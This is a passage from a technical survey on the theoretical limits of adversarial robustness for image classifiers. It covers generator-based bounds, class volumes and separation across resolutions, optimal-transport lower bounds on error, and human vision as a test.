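The searches for slow-growing regions gave only lower estimates of intrinsic robustness. An upper limit requires a mathematical description of the distribution, which an image generator provides. The generator is a function g, usually a neural network, that turns a latent vector z of random numbers into an image g(z). If the latent vector is Gaussian, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to it exactly. If g is also smooth, so that a small change to z makes only a small change to the image, the inequality carries over to the images.

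Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used this idea to derive a limit on the robustness of every classifier of generated images. (Alhussein Fawzi had also worked on the earlier comparison of random noise with attacks.)

### From latent vectors to images

The theorem uses the prediction-change definition of an adversarial example. It assumes that the generator's input z consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and that no label covers more than half of the generated images. The generator has Lipschitz constant L, so moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt.

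1. Let Bᵢ be the set of latent vectors whose images get label i. The rest of the latent space has a probability of at least one half. Write this probability as Φ(aᵢ), so that aᵢ is at least 0.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, expanding the rest by t gives it a probability of at least Φ(aᵢ + t). The part of Bᵢ within t of another label therefore has a probability of at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ).
3. The sets Bᵢ do not overlap, so these probabilities add up over all labels.
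4. A latent step of length t moves the image by at most η = Lt. Every latent vector counted in step 3 thus gives an image within η of a generated image with another label.

The share of vulnerable images is therefore at least

Σᵢ [ Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ) ] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp( −η²/(2L²) )

At η = 2L, the simplified expression on the right gives 83%, and the sum on the left is never below 95%.

Whether 2L is a small change depends on the length of a typical image. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, which is about √d. If L is 1 after this rescaling, 2L is 20% of the typical length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

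A large d is not enough by itself, because L can grow along with √d. For example, a generator of uniformly grey images can set the brightness to Φ(z₁), which spreads it evenly from black to white, and ignore all the other latent numbers. L is then 80% of the average image length for every d, so the theorem gives no small perturbations.

The full theorem replaces Lt with any increasing function ω(t) that limits how far the image can move. This function may start above zero, which allows the generator to jump between separate groups of images. In that case, the theorem gives no guarantee for budgets smaller than the jump.

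### More labels, and a misprint

The guarantee is stronger with more labels, because each label's region is smaller and more of it lies near a boundary. The next table gives the unsimplified inequality for K equally common labels.

| Number of labels K | Distance within which at least half of the images have another label | Share of images with another label within L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67L | 68% |
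| 10 | 0.36L | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.20L | 98% |

Fawzi and colleagues also give a simplified formula for K ≥ 5, but its second exponent is misprinted in the main text. According to the lemma in their appendix, the formula should be

1 − √(π/2) · exp( −t²/2 − t·√( ln( K²/(4π ln K) ) ) ), with t = η/L

The main text has η in place of the second t, which makes the claim far too strong when L is large. For example, suppose a generator multiplies the latent vector by 10, and a classifier cuts the latent space into ten equally likely slabs along one coordinate. At η = 10, about 2.3% of the images, those at the two far ends, have no other label within reach. The printed formula would allow only 0.001%.

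### Which classifiers reach the limit

For two equally common labels, the bound is exact if the boundary in latent space is flat and the generator stretches all distances by exactly L, though the same boundary may be highly curved in pixel space. The bound cannot be exact for more than two labels, although Fawzi and colleagues say it is if flat boundaries separate them. Exactness would require every label's region to be a half-space, and three half-spaces cannot divide a space without overlapping.

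A classifier is much less robust when its class regions are scattered than when a flat boundary separates them. In the paper's example, the latent space is divided into unit cubes with alternating labels, like a chessboard. With 100 latent numbers, at least 99.4% of latent vectors are within 0.05 of a vector with the other label. With a single flat boundary through the centre, the share is 4%.

### Attacks that leave the generator's range

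The neighbours in the theorem are images that the generator can produce. Fawzi and colleagues call the distance to the nearest such neighbour with another label the in-distribution robustness. The unconstrained robustness is the distance to the nearest input of any kind with another label, and it can be much smaller. But they show that a defender can always modify a classifier so that its unconstrained robustness is at least half the in-distribution robustness.

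The repaired classifier gives any input x′ the label of the generated image closest to it. Suppose x′ is at distance r from a generated image x and gets a different label from x. The generated image closest to x′ has the same label as x′ and is at most r from x′, so it is at most 2r from x. The in-distribution robustness at x is therefore at most 2r.

So errors outside the data, like those of the network that classified drawings of curves, need not limit robustness if the defender has an exact generator and can find the closest generated image. Finding that image is hard because the generator is a neural network and the distance can have many local minima.

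### One perturbation for two classifiers

Attackers often find that a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images, and that for each label, the first classifier's share plus δ is at most one half. With probability at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp( −η²/(2L²) ) − 2δ

a single perturbation of length at most η changes both labels. The proof expands the set of latent vectors that neither classifier assigns to label i. If both classifiers have an error rate of 1%, they disagree on at most 2% of images, and at η = 2L at least 79% of images have such a shared perturbation.

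The theorem shows that shared perturbations exist, but not that an attack on one classifier will find such a perturbation. The two classifiers may also give the perturbed image different new labels.

### When the generator is only approximate

Because no generator reproduces photographs exactly, Fawzi and colleagues measure the generator's error by a transport cost like the one in Dohmatob's theorem, but using the average distance instead of the root mean square. If this cost is at most δ, the average distance from a real image to the nearest image with a different label is at most 0.80L + δ for two equally common labels and 0.47L + δ for ten.

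The added δ matters a great deal for imperceptible changes. If each real image differed from its generated partner by about 3% of the range in every pixel value, δ would be about 1.74 for a CIFAR-sized image, which is as large as the whole budget of a standard attack. The paper does not measure δ for its generators, so its numerical limits apply only to generated images.

### The limits for house numbers and CIFAR-10

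Fawzi and colleagues trained one DCGAN, an early kind of generative adversarial network (GAN), on SVHN and another on CIFAR-10. In a GAN, the generator learns to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. Both generators took 100 latent numbers as input.

To estimate smoothness, they took 100 latent vectors and searched near each one for the latent vector that changed the image most. They then attacked several trained networks. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images get another label, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector or an image.

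| Dataset and classifier | Error rate | Latent distance | Image distance, in-distribution | Image distance, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, limit for any classifier | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN, two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit for any classifier | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
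| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The latent limit needs no assumption about smoothness, and the networks' robustness is within a factor of about two to six of it. The image limits are far looser. On CIFAR-10, perturbations a fiftieth the size of the limit can fool the adversarially trained network, and perturbations a five-hundredth the size can fool the ordinary Wide ResNet. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that the smoothness assumption causes much of this gap, because it treats every latent step as if it changed the image as much as a step in the most sensitive direction.

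A limit of 10% is also too large to make imperceptible attacks inevitable. For an image of length 27.7, as in the earlier rough calculation, 10% is an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, compared with 1.74 for a shift of 8/255 in every value. The true limit could be higher still, because the search for the most sensitive nearby latent vector can miss it, which makes the generator look smoother than it is and lowers the computed limit.

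Adversarial training multiplied the unconstrained distance by ten but the in-distribution distance by only 1.4. This suggests that it mostly removed errors outside the generator's range. Fawzi and colleagues also note that the ratio between the two distances fell from about 8 to 2 as the SVHN networks became more complex, and they connect this drop with the theorem on repaired classifiers. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks do not fit this pattern, since the ratio was 21 for VGG and 30 for the more accurate Wide ResNet.

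### A separate generator for each class

A single smooth generator has to pass gradually from one class to another, and it must be steep wherever it crosses a gap between them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* by using conditional generators, which amount to a separate function gᵢ for each class. Their theorem uses the error-region definition, so it bounds intrinsic robustness directly.

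Their smoothness condition is local. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random latent vector must be such that no step of length up to r from it moves the image by more than L times the length of the step. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of the data and the classifier's risk on it is rᵢ, then for any budget ε up to rL,

adversarial risk ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · Φ( Φ⁻¹(rᵢ) + ε/L ) − δ

The proof applies the Gaussian inequality to the errors within each class. If ε equals L, for example, a risk of 5% in every class becomes an adversarial risk of about 26%.

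For handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional GAN with 100 latent numbers. For photographs, they used BigGAN, a much stronger generator with 120 latent numbers, restricted it to ten ImageNet classes, and shrank its images to 32 by 32 pixels. They estimated L with r = 0.5 and δ = 0.001. For each of 1,000 latent vectors, they tried 2,000 random steps and recorded the largest stretch, then took the 99.9th percentile of the 1,000 results. The estimates were 7.9 for the digit 0, 10.3 for the digit 4 and 14.5 for jeeps. The estimate for an unconditional generator of all ten digits was 27.

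They report that with L = 27, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues is vacuous for every budget below 3.0. This is true of the simplified formulas, but the unsimplified inequality is never vacuous. For ten equally common labels, it guarantees that 18% of images are vulnerable at a budget of 3.0.

They then trained classifiers on tens of thousands of generated images and attacked them on new ones. TRADES in the table is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

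| Data and training method | No attack | ε = 1.0 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, certified training | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Digits, TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| Digits, estimated limit for a risk of 1.5% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, adversarial training | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
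| Ten ImageNet classes, TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, estimated limit for a risk of 15% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

At a budget of 3.0, the limit is only 5 percentage points below the accuracy without an attack, but the best network for photographs is 52 points below the limit. The theorem therefore explains little of these networks' vulnerability, even on images from a generator with a Gaussian latent vector.

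The limits in the table are for a classifier that errs at the stated rate in every class. A classifier that puts its errors into as few classes as possible could do somewhat better. For the photographs, it could misclassify all of one class and half of another, which would raise the limit at 3.0 from 80% to about 84%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure underestimates L. Random steps rarely align with the most sensitive direction, which is also why random noise is a poor attack. If one of the 120 latent directions stretched the image far more than the others, the best of 2,000 random steps would typically show only about a third of that stretch. If L were three times the estimate, the limit for photographs at 3.0 would be about 83.5%, so a better estimate could only widen the gap between the limit and the trained networks.

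A high upper limit does not show that robust classifiers exist, since the theorem may be too weak to rule them out. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by attacking the same networks using only images from the generator. The networks were much more robust to this attack, and on the photographs this in-distribution robustness was close to the limit. This matters because a classifier can be wrong on certain generated images and right on everything else. If the classes are far enough apart, such a classifier's robustness to every attack equals its in-distribution robustness. Intrinsic robustness is therefore at least as high as the in-distribution robustness of any network with the required risk.

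But this attack can easily miss errors, because it searches over latent vectors while the budget applies to pixels, and because it can get stuck in local optima. The measured values are therefore not guaranteed lower bounds. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the inevitability results do not apply to real image distributions. Their evidence comes from generated images, but it supports the same conclusion as the searches on real datasets by Prescott and colleagues.

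### Can smooth generators represent photographs?

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem covers any way of assigning labels, including a person's. If photographs came from a very smooth generator with very many latent dimensions, small changes would alter what people see in most of them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, which experiments on people would have to test, photographs do not come from such a generator. With 100 latent dimensions there is no contradiction, because the upper limits on robustness are still large. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that generators of complex images may need fewer dimensions or less smoothness, and mention conditional generators as an example of less smooth ones.

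Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how steep a generator has to be. For two equally common Gaussian classes with standard deviation σ and means a distance D apart, they proved that

L ≥ σ · exp( D²/(8σ²) )

If the means are 10σ apart, L is at least 268,000σ, which is too large for the theorem on classifiers to give a useful limit. No Lipschitz generator can exactly reproduce classes that are completely disconnected.

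A smoother generator has to produce images that belong to neither class. Salmona and colleagues show that if two equally common, disconnected classes are at least 2L apart, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant, then the generated and real probabilities of some set of images differ by at least 34 percentage points. A local smoothness condition, which ignores the steep part of the latent space, does not solve this problem, because the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 38% of latent vectors lie within 0.5 of the boundary between two equally common classes. So a single generator cannot both be smooth enough to make attacks inevitable and respect a wide gap between classes.

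Using a separate generator for each class removes this conflict, but each generator must still reproduce the variation within its class. An L-Lipschitz generator cannot give its images a standard deviation above L in any direction. In the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 class whose average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1, L must be at least 5.5.

### Diffusion models and the shape of generated data

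The published limits above come from GANs. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, have since become leading image generators. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, diffusion models fitted well-separated groups of data that GANs handled badly, even though the network applied at each step was fairly smooth. Many smooth steps can combine into a very steep function. If each of 1,000 steps stretches distances by 1%, together they can stretch them by a factor of about 21,000.

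The Gaussian argument still applies when a generator adds more noise after the initial noise. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, treat the initial noise and all later noise as one long Gaussian vector, and the whole sequence of steps as a single Lipschitz function of that vector. The vector can be very long, but the isoperimetric inequality does not depend on its dimension. The function's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants for the individual steps.

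They conclude that neither GANs nor diffusion models with Gaussian noise can reproduce heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are fairly common. When they trained both kinds of model on 10,000 points from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the generated points matched the centre of the distribution but included no outliers. A GAN trained on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices also produced too few extreme days. These tests have little bearing on photographs, because pixel values are bounded and every bounded distribution has light tails. For photographs, what matters is how large the constant L has to be.

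In *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions under which the constant does not grow with the number of steps. They argue that if the denoising process brings nearby points closer together, each class of generated images is approximately concentrated, meaning that any quantity that changes slowly from image to image is close to its average for nearly all images in the class.

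That does not mean that small perturbations are effective. Ghane and colleagues found that the variance of diffusion-generated images falls from one principal direction to the next roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. With exactly these variances, one standard deviation in the leading direction is 78% of the typical distance from the class average, however many dimensions there are. L is at least that standard deviation, so a budget of 2L exceeds the typical distance. Concentration on this scale is therefore compatible with robust classifiers.

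Generated images may also be simpler than real ones. *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020) proved that the features a network computes from GAN images are concentrated, and that for many standard classifiers these features behave like a mixture of Gaussians with the same means and covariances. Experiments with BigGAN images and several networks confirmed this. Ghane and colleagues observed that the test error of linear classifiers on diffusion-generated images also matches the error on such a mixture.

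Ghane and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bruno Loureiro and co-workers in which a Gaussian model predicted the test error of logistic regression well for GAN images but not for CIFAR-10 photographs. In 2023, another group also found that the Gaussian prediction failed on CIFAR-10 unless they first transformed the images. These results show that a generator can produce convincing images and still miss statistical structure that affects a classifier's errors. They do not show whether the limits computed from generators are too strict or too lenient for photographs, because the test errors of linear classifiers do not measure concentration.

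## How compact and how separate image classes are

The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples for a class of images that is compact enough, and a robust classifier can exist only if the classes lie far enough apart. Researchers have tried to measure both properties on real images and how they change with resolution. Raising the resolution is the easiest way to add dimensions, and the concentration argument seems to imply that more dimensions make images easier to attack.

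### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues tested this prediction by enlarging the MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a 28 by 28 image becomes 56 by 56, which raises the dimension from 784 to 3,136 without adding any detail to the image.

Their theorem compares the limits that apply to all classifiers at the two sizes. Suppose that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable on at least a share p of some class at an ℓ2 budget of ε. Then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable on at least a share p of that class at a budget of bε. The converse also holds. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other:

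1. A classifier for large digits can handle a small digit if you enlarge the digit first. Enlarging repeats each changed value b² times, so a change of length ε becomes one of length bε. Any attack on the small digit therefore gives an attack of length bε on the large one.
2. A classifier for small digits can handle a large digit if you average each block first. Averaging reduces a change of length bε to one of length at most ε, so any attack on the large digit gives an attack of length at most ε on the small one.

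The length of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the limit relative to that length and the mean squared change per pixel value both stay the same.

Real networks behaved differently. With ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were far easier to fool than those for the originals. Since the limit had not moved, the training must have caused the difference. With adversarial training, the budget needed to fool the networks doubled each time the image's side length doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the theorem predicts for the limit. Vulnerability also rose steeply around a critical budget.

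These two patterns are weak evidence that the adversarially trained networks were close to the limit, though Shafahi and colleagues took them as a sign of it. A network far from the limit would show the same doubling if it averaged neighbouring pixels, and vulnerability rises steeply in any network for which most images are about equally far from an error.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly the same dimension (3,072) and the same number of classes. The photographs were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so dimension alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that photographs are more varied, which would make the peak density U of each class lower and the cube theorem stronger. But the enlarged digits fill no volume, so their U is infinite, and later measurements of U for small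 photographs are far above the level at which the theorem becomes vacuous. The theorem is therefore vacuous for both datasets and can't explain why the photographs are more vulnerable.

### Class volumes at several resolutions

Copying pixels adds no detail, whereas a sharper photograph does contain new information. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started from large images and shrank them to several sizes. They used three collections:

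- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

To estimate the volume of a class, they put a box around its images. The sides of the box follow the principal components of the class, and each side is just long enough to hold every image in the sample. The volume V is the product of the n side lengths, and the decay rate is

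λ = −ln(V) / n

The typical side length (the geometric mean) is e^(−λ). If λ stays above a fixed positive value as n grows, the volume shrinks at least exponentially, and the class is localized in the sense of Pal and colleagues.

| Images | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
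| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

The typical side of a VegSeed box falls from 0.45 at the lowest resolution to 0.05 at the highest. Most of this compactness is shared by the whole collection rather than specific to each class. At 96 by 96 pixels, a typical side of a Food-30 class box is still about two thirds as long as a side of the box around all 30 classes.

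These volumes make the cube theorem useless for such images. For the average VegSeed class at 32 by 32 pixels, V is about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, so U is at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷. The theorem's lower bound on the share of vulnerable images stays below zero until ε reaches about 28, which is half the diagonal of the image cube. At 96 by 96 pixels, it stays below zero until ε reaches about 160, nearly the full diagonal of 166. The theorem therefore becomes weaker as the resolution rises, even when ε is measured relative to the diagonal.

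The bound becomes informative at a mean squared change γ of roughly λ/π, which is 0.58 for VegSeed at 64 by 64 pixels. In actual attacks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fooled the most robust of their networks at that resolution on 90% of images with a γ of at most 0.00067.

### How far to trust the volumes

The estimates of λ are based on few original images. A VegSeed class has 300 photographs, which can vary in at most 299 independent directions. Even the smallest images have 3,072 dimensions, so a box around the originals alone would have no volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. In most directions, the length of the box depends on these alterations and not on how seeds differ. The researchers describe the copies as a numerical device and do not claim that the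 copies represent the true distribution.

The number of copies also matters. Each class had at least 30,000 images after augmentation, barely more than the 27,648 dimensions of a 96 by 96 pixel image. With so few images relative to dimensions, principal components pick out directions in which the sample happens to vary unusually little. For 30,000 independent points of Gaussian noise, this effect alone would raise λ by about 0.39 at 96 by 96 pixels, but only 0.03 at 32 by 32. Altered copies of the same 300 photographs are far from independent, so the true effect may be larger. Part of the rise in the table therefore probably comes from the method.

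A box fitted to a sample of images is also too small for new ones. If the axes had been fixed in advance, a new image from the same distribution would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of falling outside the range of 30,000 earlier images on any given axis. With 27,648 independent axes, only about one new image in six would lie inside the whole box, but localization by definition requires a set that holds nearly all of the class. The paper reports no test on images left out of the fit.

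These objections don't change the conclusion about the cube theorem. At 32 by 32 pixels and an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, the bound is informative only if λ is below 0.004, and the lowest average in the table is 200 times that. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are so strongly correlated that no plausible correction would bring λ that low.

However, a high λ does not make a robust classifier easier to find. For example, enlarging the digits by duplicating pixels reduces the volume of every class to zero, but the limit on robustness per pixel value stays the same.

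### Attacks at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked trained networks at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They combined four architectures with four treatments: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and denoising of the input. They did this for three image collections at each resolution, for 192 networks in total. For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest change that caused a mistake, and they recorded the mean squared change that was enough for 90% of the images.

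For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell from the lowest resolution to the highest by a factor of 5.6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB.

The two larger factors depend partly on which network was most robust. On VegSeed, that was an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 64 pixels and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the other sizes. The figure for the ResNet-50 alone fell by a factor of 5.6, the same as on Food-30. On ResynthDB, the factor ranged from about 6 to about 340, depending on the network. Telling image generators apart may also depend on faint traces that are lost when images are shrunk, so the task may change with resolution.

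A lower mean squared change does not imply a shorter perturbation, because a larger image has more values to change. The ℓ2 length is √(nγ). On Food-30, the same network design, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, was the most robust at every size:

| Side in pixels | Mean squared change for 90% success | ℓ2 length | ℓ2 length if the mean squared change had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
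| 128 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 256 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 | 12.3 |

The length grew by a factor of 2.6, whereas duplicating pixels would make the limit grow by a factor of 6.25. The cube theorem with a constant U predicts no growth, in which case the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. The measured networks therefore became harder to fool in ℓ2 distance at higher resolution, but by less than the larger images would allow.

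Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the fall in mean squared change. Shafahi and colleagues' averaging argument largely rules out geometry. A classifier for 256-by-256-pixel photographs can average each 4-by-4 block of pixels and pass the resulting 64-by-64 image to a network built for that size. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so averaging cannot increase the mean squared change. If the small images are block averages of the large ones, the combined classifier is at least as robust per pixel value as the 64-by-64 network.

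By this measure, the most robust small network was nine times as robust on VegSeed as the most robust network for 256 by 256 pixel images, and 3.7 times as robust on Food-30. Shrinking the images first would have preserved most or all of this advantage, though the researchers shrank their images by interpolation, which is not quite the same as averaging. Networks for small images generally made more mistakes without an attack. So trained networks lose robustness per pixel value as the resolution rises, although the best possible classifier does not.

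The architecture based on CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the encoder's input always has the same dimension. Without any defence, this architecture's mean squared change on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5, so the number of inputs to the network cannot be the whole cause. A larger picture gives the attacker more values to control and also contains finer detail, but the experiment does not separate these two changes.

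### Distances between classes

The volume of the classes doesn't show whether they are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image of another class. If all these distances exceed 2ε, some classifier labels every image in the collection correctly even after a change of up to ε. Restricted ImageNet, in the table below, is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

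| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few faulty training images. SVHN has one image that appears twice with different labels and one that is mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between classes would allow a perturbation budget of 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255.

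Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these datasets. They built a classifier that chooses the nearest class, using a score that changes only gradually as the image changes. A network therefore does not need an abrupt boundary to be both accurate and robust.

However, distances between sampled images are poor evidence about the underlying distribution. In a collection of 50,000 images of pure static, with 3,072 values each and labels assigned by coin toss, even the closest two images would differ by about 0.92 in at least one value. This collection would be more widely separated than any in the table, yet no classifier could predict the label of a new image better than chance. Two images are far apart in ℓ∞ if even one of their thousands of values differs greatly, and one nearly always does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements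 do not prove that the underlying distributions are separated, but they argue that close pairs must at least be rare, because none turned up between the test and training images.

The test images are better evidence than the training images, but *Adversarial Feature Alignment* points out that an image can be far from every other class and even farther from its own.

The 2024 paper calls such data misaligned. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image misclassifies such an image even before an attack.

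*OCCAM* (2024) extends the measurements to the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and finds that these classes are also separated. But it measures distances between features that trained networks compute, and a tiny change to the pixels can move those features a long way.

### The fewest errors that any classifier can make

The smallest distance in a collection depends on a single pair of images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, instead calculated how many errors the close pairs force on a classifier. For two classes with k images each, the method works as follows:

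1. Link two images of different classes if they are at most 2ε apart. An attacker can turn both into the same picture, so a classifier can get at most one of them right.
2. Pair up as many linked images as possible, using each image only once. Every pair costs at least one error.
3. If there are M pairs, at least M of the 2k images are wrong under attack. A classical theorem on matchings shows that some classifier makes exactly M errors.

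Pairing the images is an optimal transport problem, like the one in Dohmatob's theorem. Here, moving an image counts as 0 if the distance is at most 2ε and as 1 otherwise. Unlike the concentration theorems that assume the classifier already makes some errors, this limit can be informative even for a classifier that makes none without an attack.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. They used the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST and the classes numbered 3 and 7 in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In ℓ∞ distance, the limit for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero errors until the budget reached 0.5, at which an attacker can turn every image the same mid-grey. For CIFAR-10, the limit was zero errors up to a budget of about 0.2, while the defences of the time worked only up to 0.1.

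In ℓ2 distance, adversarial training stopped working at a budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Training failed at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10 even though its classes are much further apart than those of the other two datasets, as measured by the budget needed to force every classifier to guess. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values as the others, which accounts for some of the extra distance, but a larger distance should still make the task easier at a given budget.

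### Ten classes at once

With more than two classes, the best possible accuracy under attack depends on more than which pairs of images an attacker can turn into the same picture. Suppose that three equally common images belong to different classes and that the attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture. If no single picture can be made from all three, a classifier that guesses between the two possible labels is right half the time. If there is such a picture, no classifier can be right more than a third of the time. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) expresses the problem as a linear program. The program assigns each image a probability of being classified correctly under attack, requires these probabilities to add up to at most 1 in every group of images that can be turned into the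 same picture, and maximises the average.

For three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships) with 1,000 images each, TRADES adversarial training could not get the error rate much below 60% at an ℓ2 budget where the lower limit on error was near zero. For all ten classes, the full optimization problem was too large to solve, but Dai and colleagues could compute upper and lower bounds on the answer. At small budgets, the bounds nearly met, and including conflicting groups of three or four images hardly changed the result. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 had 3 million conflicting groups of three and 10 million of four, but including them did not change the lower bound.

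They also compared the limits with the best certified classifiers on a public leaderboard:

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Error rate of the best certified classifier | Limit on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0 |

Certification has improved little at a budget of 1.0. In 2026, Emmanouilidis and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 40.5% on CIFAR-10, which means a certified error rate of 59.5%. The true error rate can be lower, because a classifier may resist attacks that its certificate does not cover.

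### From training images to new ones

The limit can be zero on a training set but well above zero for the whole distribution. An example is the earlier pair of equally common Gaussian classes with means 10σ apart, now in 3,072 dimensions. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the lowest possible error rate at an ℓ2 budget of ε is Φ(−(5σ − ε)/σ), so at 5σ no classifier can do better than guessing. But in a sample of 2,000 points from each class, the closest two points of different classes are typically about 74σ apart, so the matching method would give a limit of zero up to a budget of about 37σ.

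The optimal-transport figures are exact for the images in the sample but optimistic for new ones. Adding images can only reveal more conflicts, and in thousands of dimensions, finding the conflicts that matter may take an impossible number of images. The error may be smaller for photographs, because they vary much less freely than Gaussian noise, but none of these studies measures it.

Given these figures, conflicts between images cannot explain why adversarial training fails on its own training set. Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks may be unable to represent the right boundary or that the optimisation may fail to find it. Larger architectures helped only slightly at small budgets and not at all at larger ones.

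Yang and colleagues found that the three most robust training methods they tested were also much less accurate on new images than on their training images, both with and without an attack. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed these gaps for two of the methods and improved their accuracy on new images under attack.

The distance between classes is also a poor guide to how large the perturbations used in training should be. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 had the best overall accuracy when the perturbations were less than a fifth as large as the class separation would allow.

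## Human vision and robust networks as tests of the claim

The theorems apply to every classifier, including people. People sometimes mislabel photographs, but the small pixel changes that fool networks don't seem to affect human judgments. If both observations are right, the distribution of photographs cannot be concentrated at perturbations of that size.

### The argument from human vision

Suppose a person has risk r on some collection of photographs and adversarial risk a at budget ε. Every classifier with risk r has an adversarial risk of at least h(r, ε), so h(r, ε) is at most a. A person who mislabels 1% of the photographs and rarely errs under attack would therefore refute the claim that the photographs are concentrated, just as a slow-growing half-space does.

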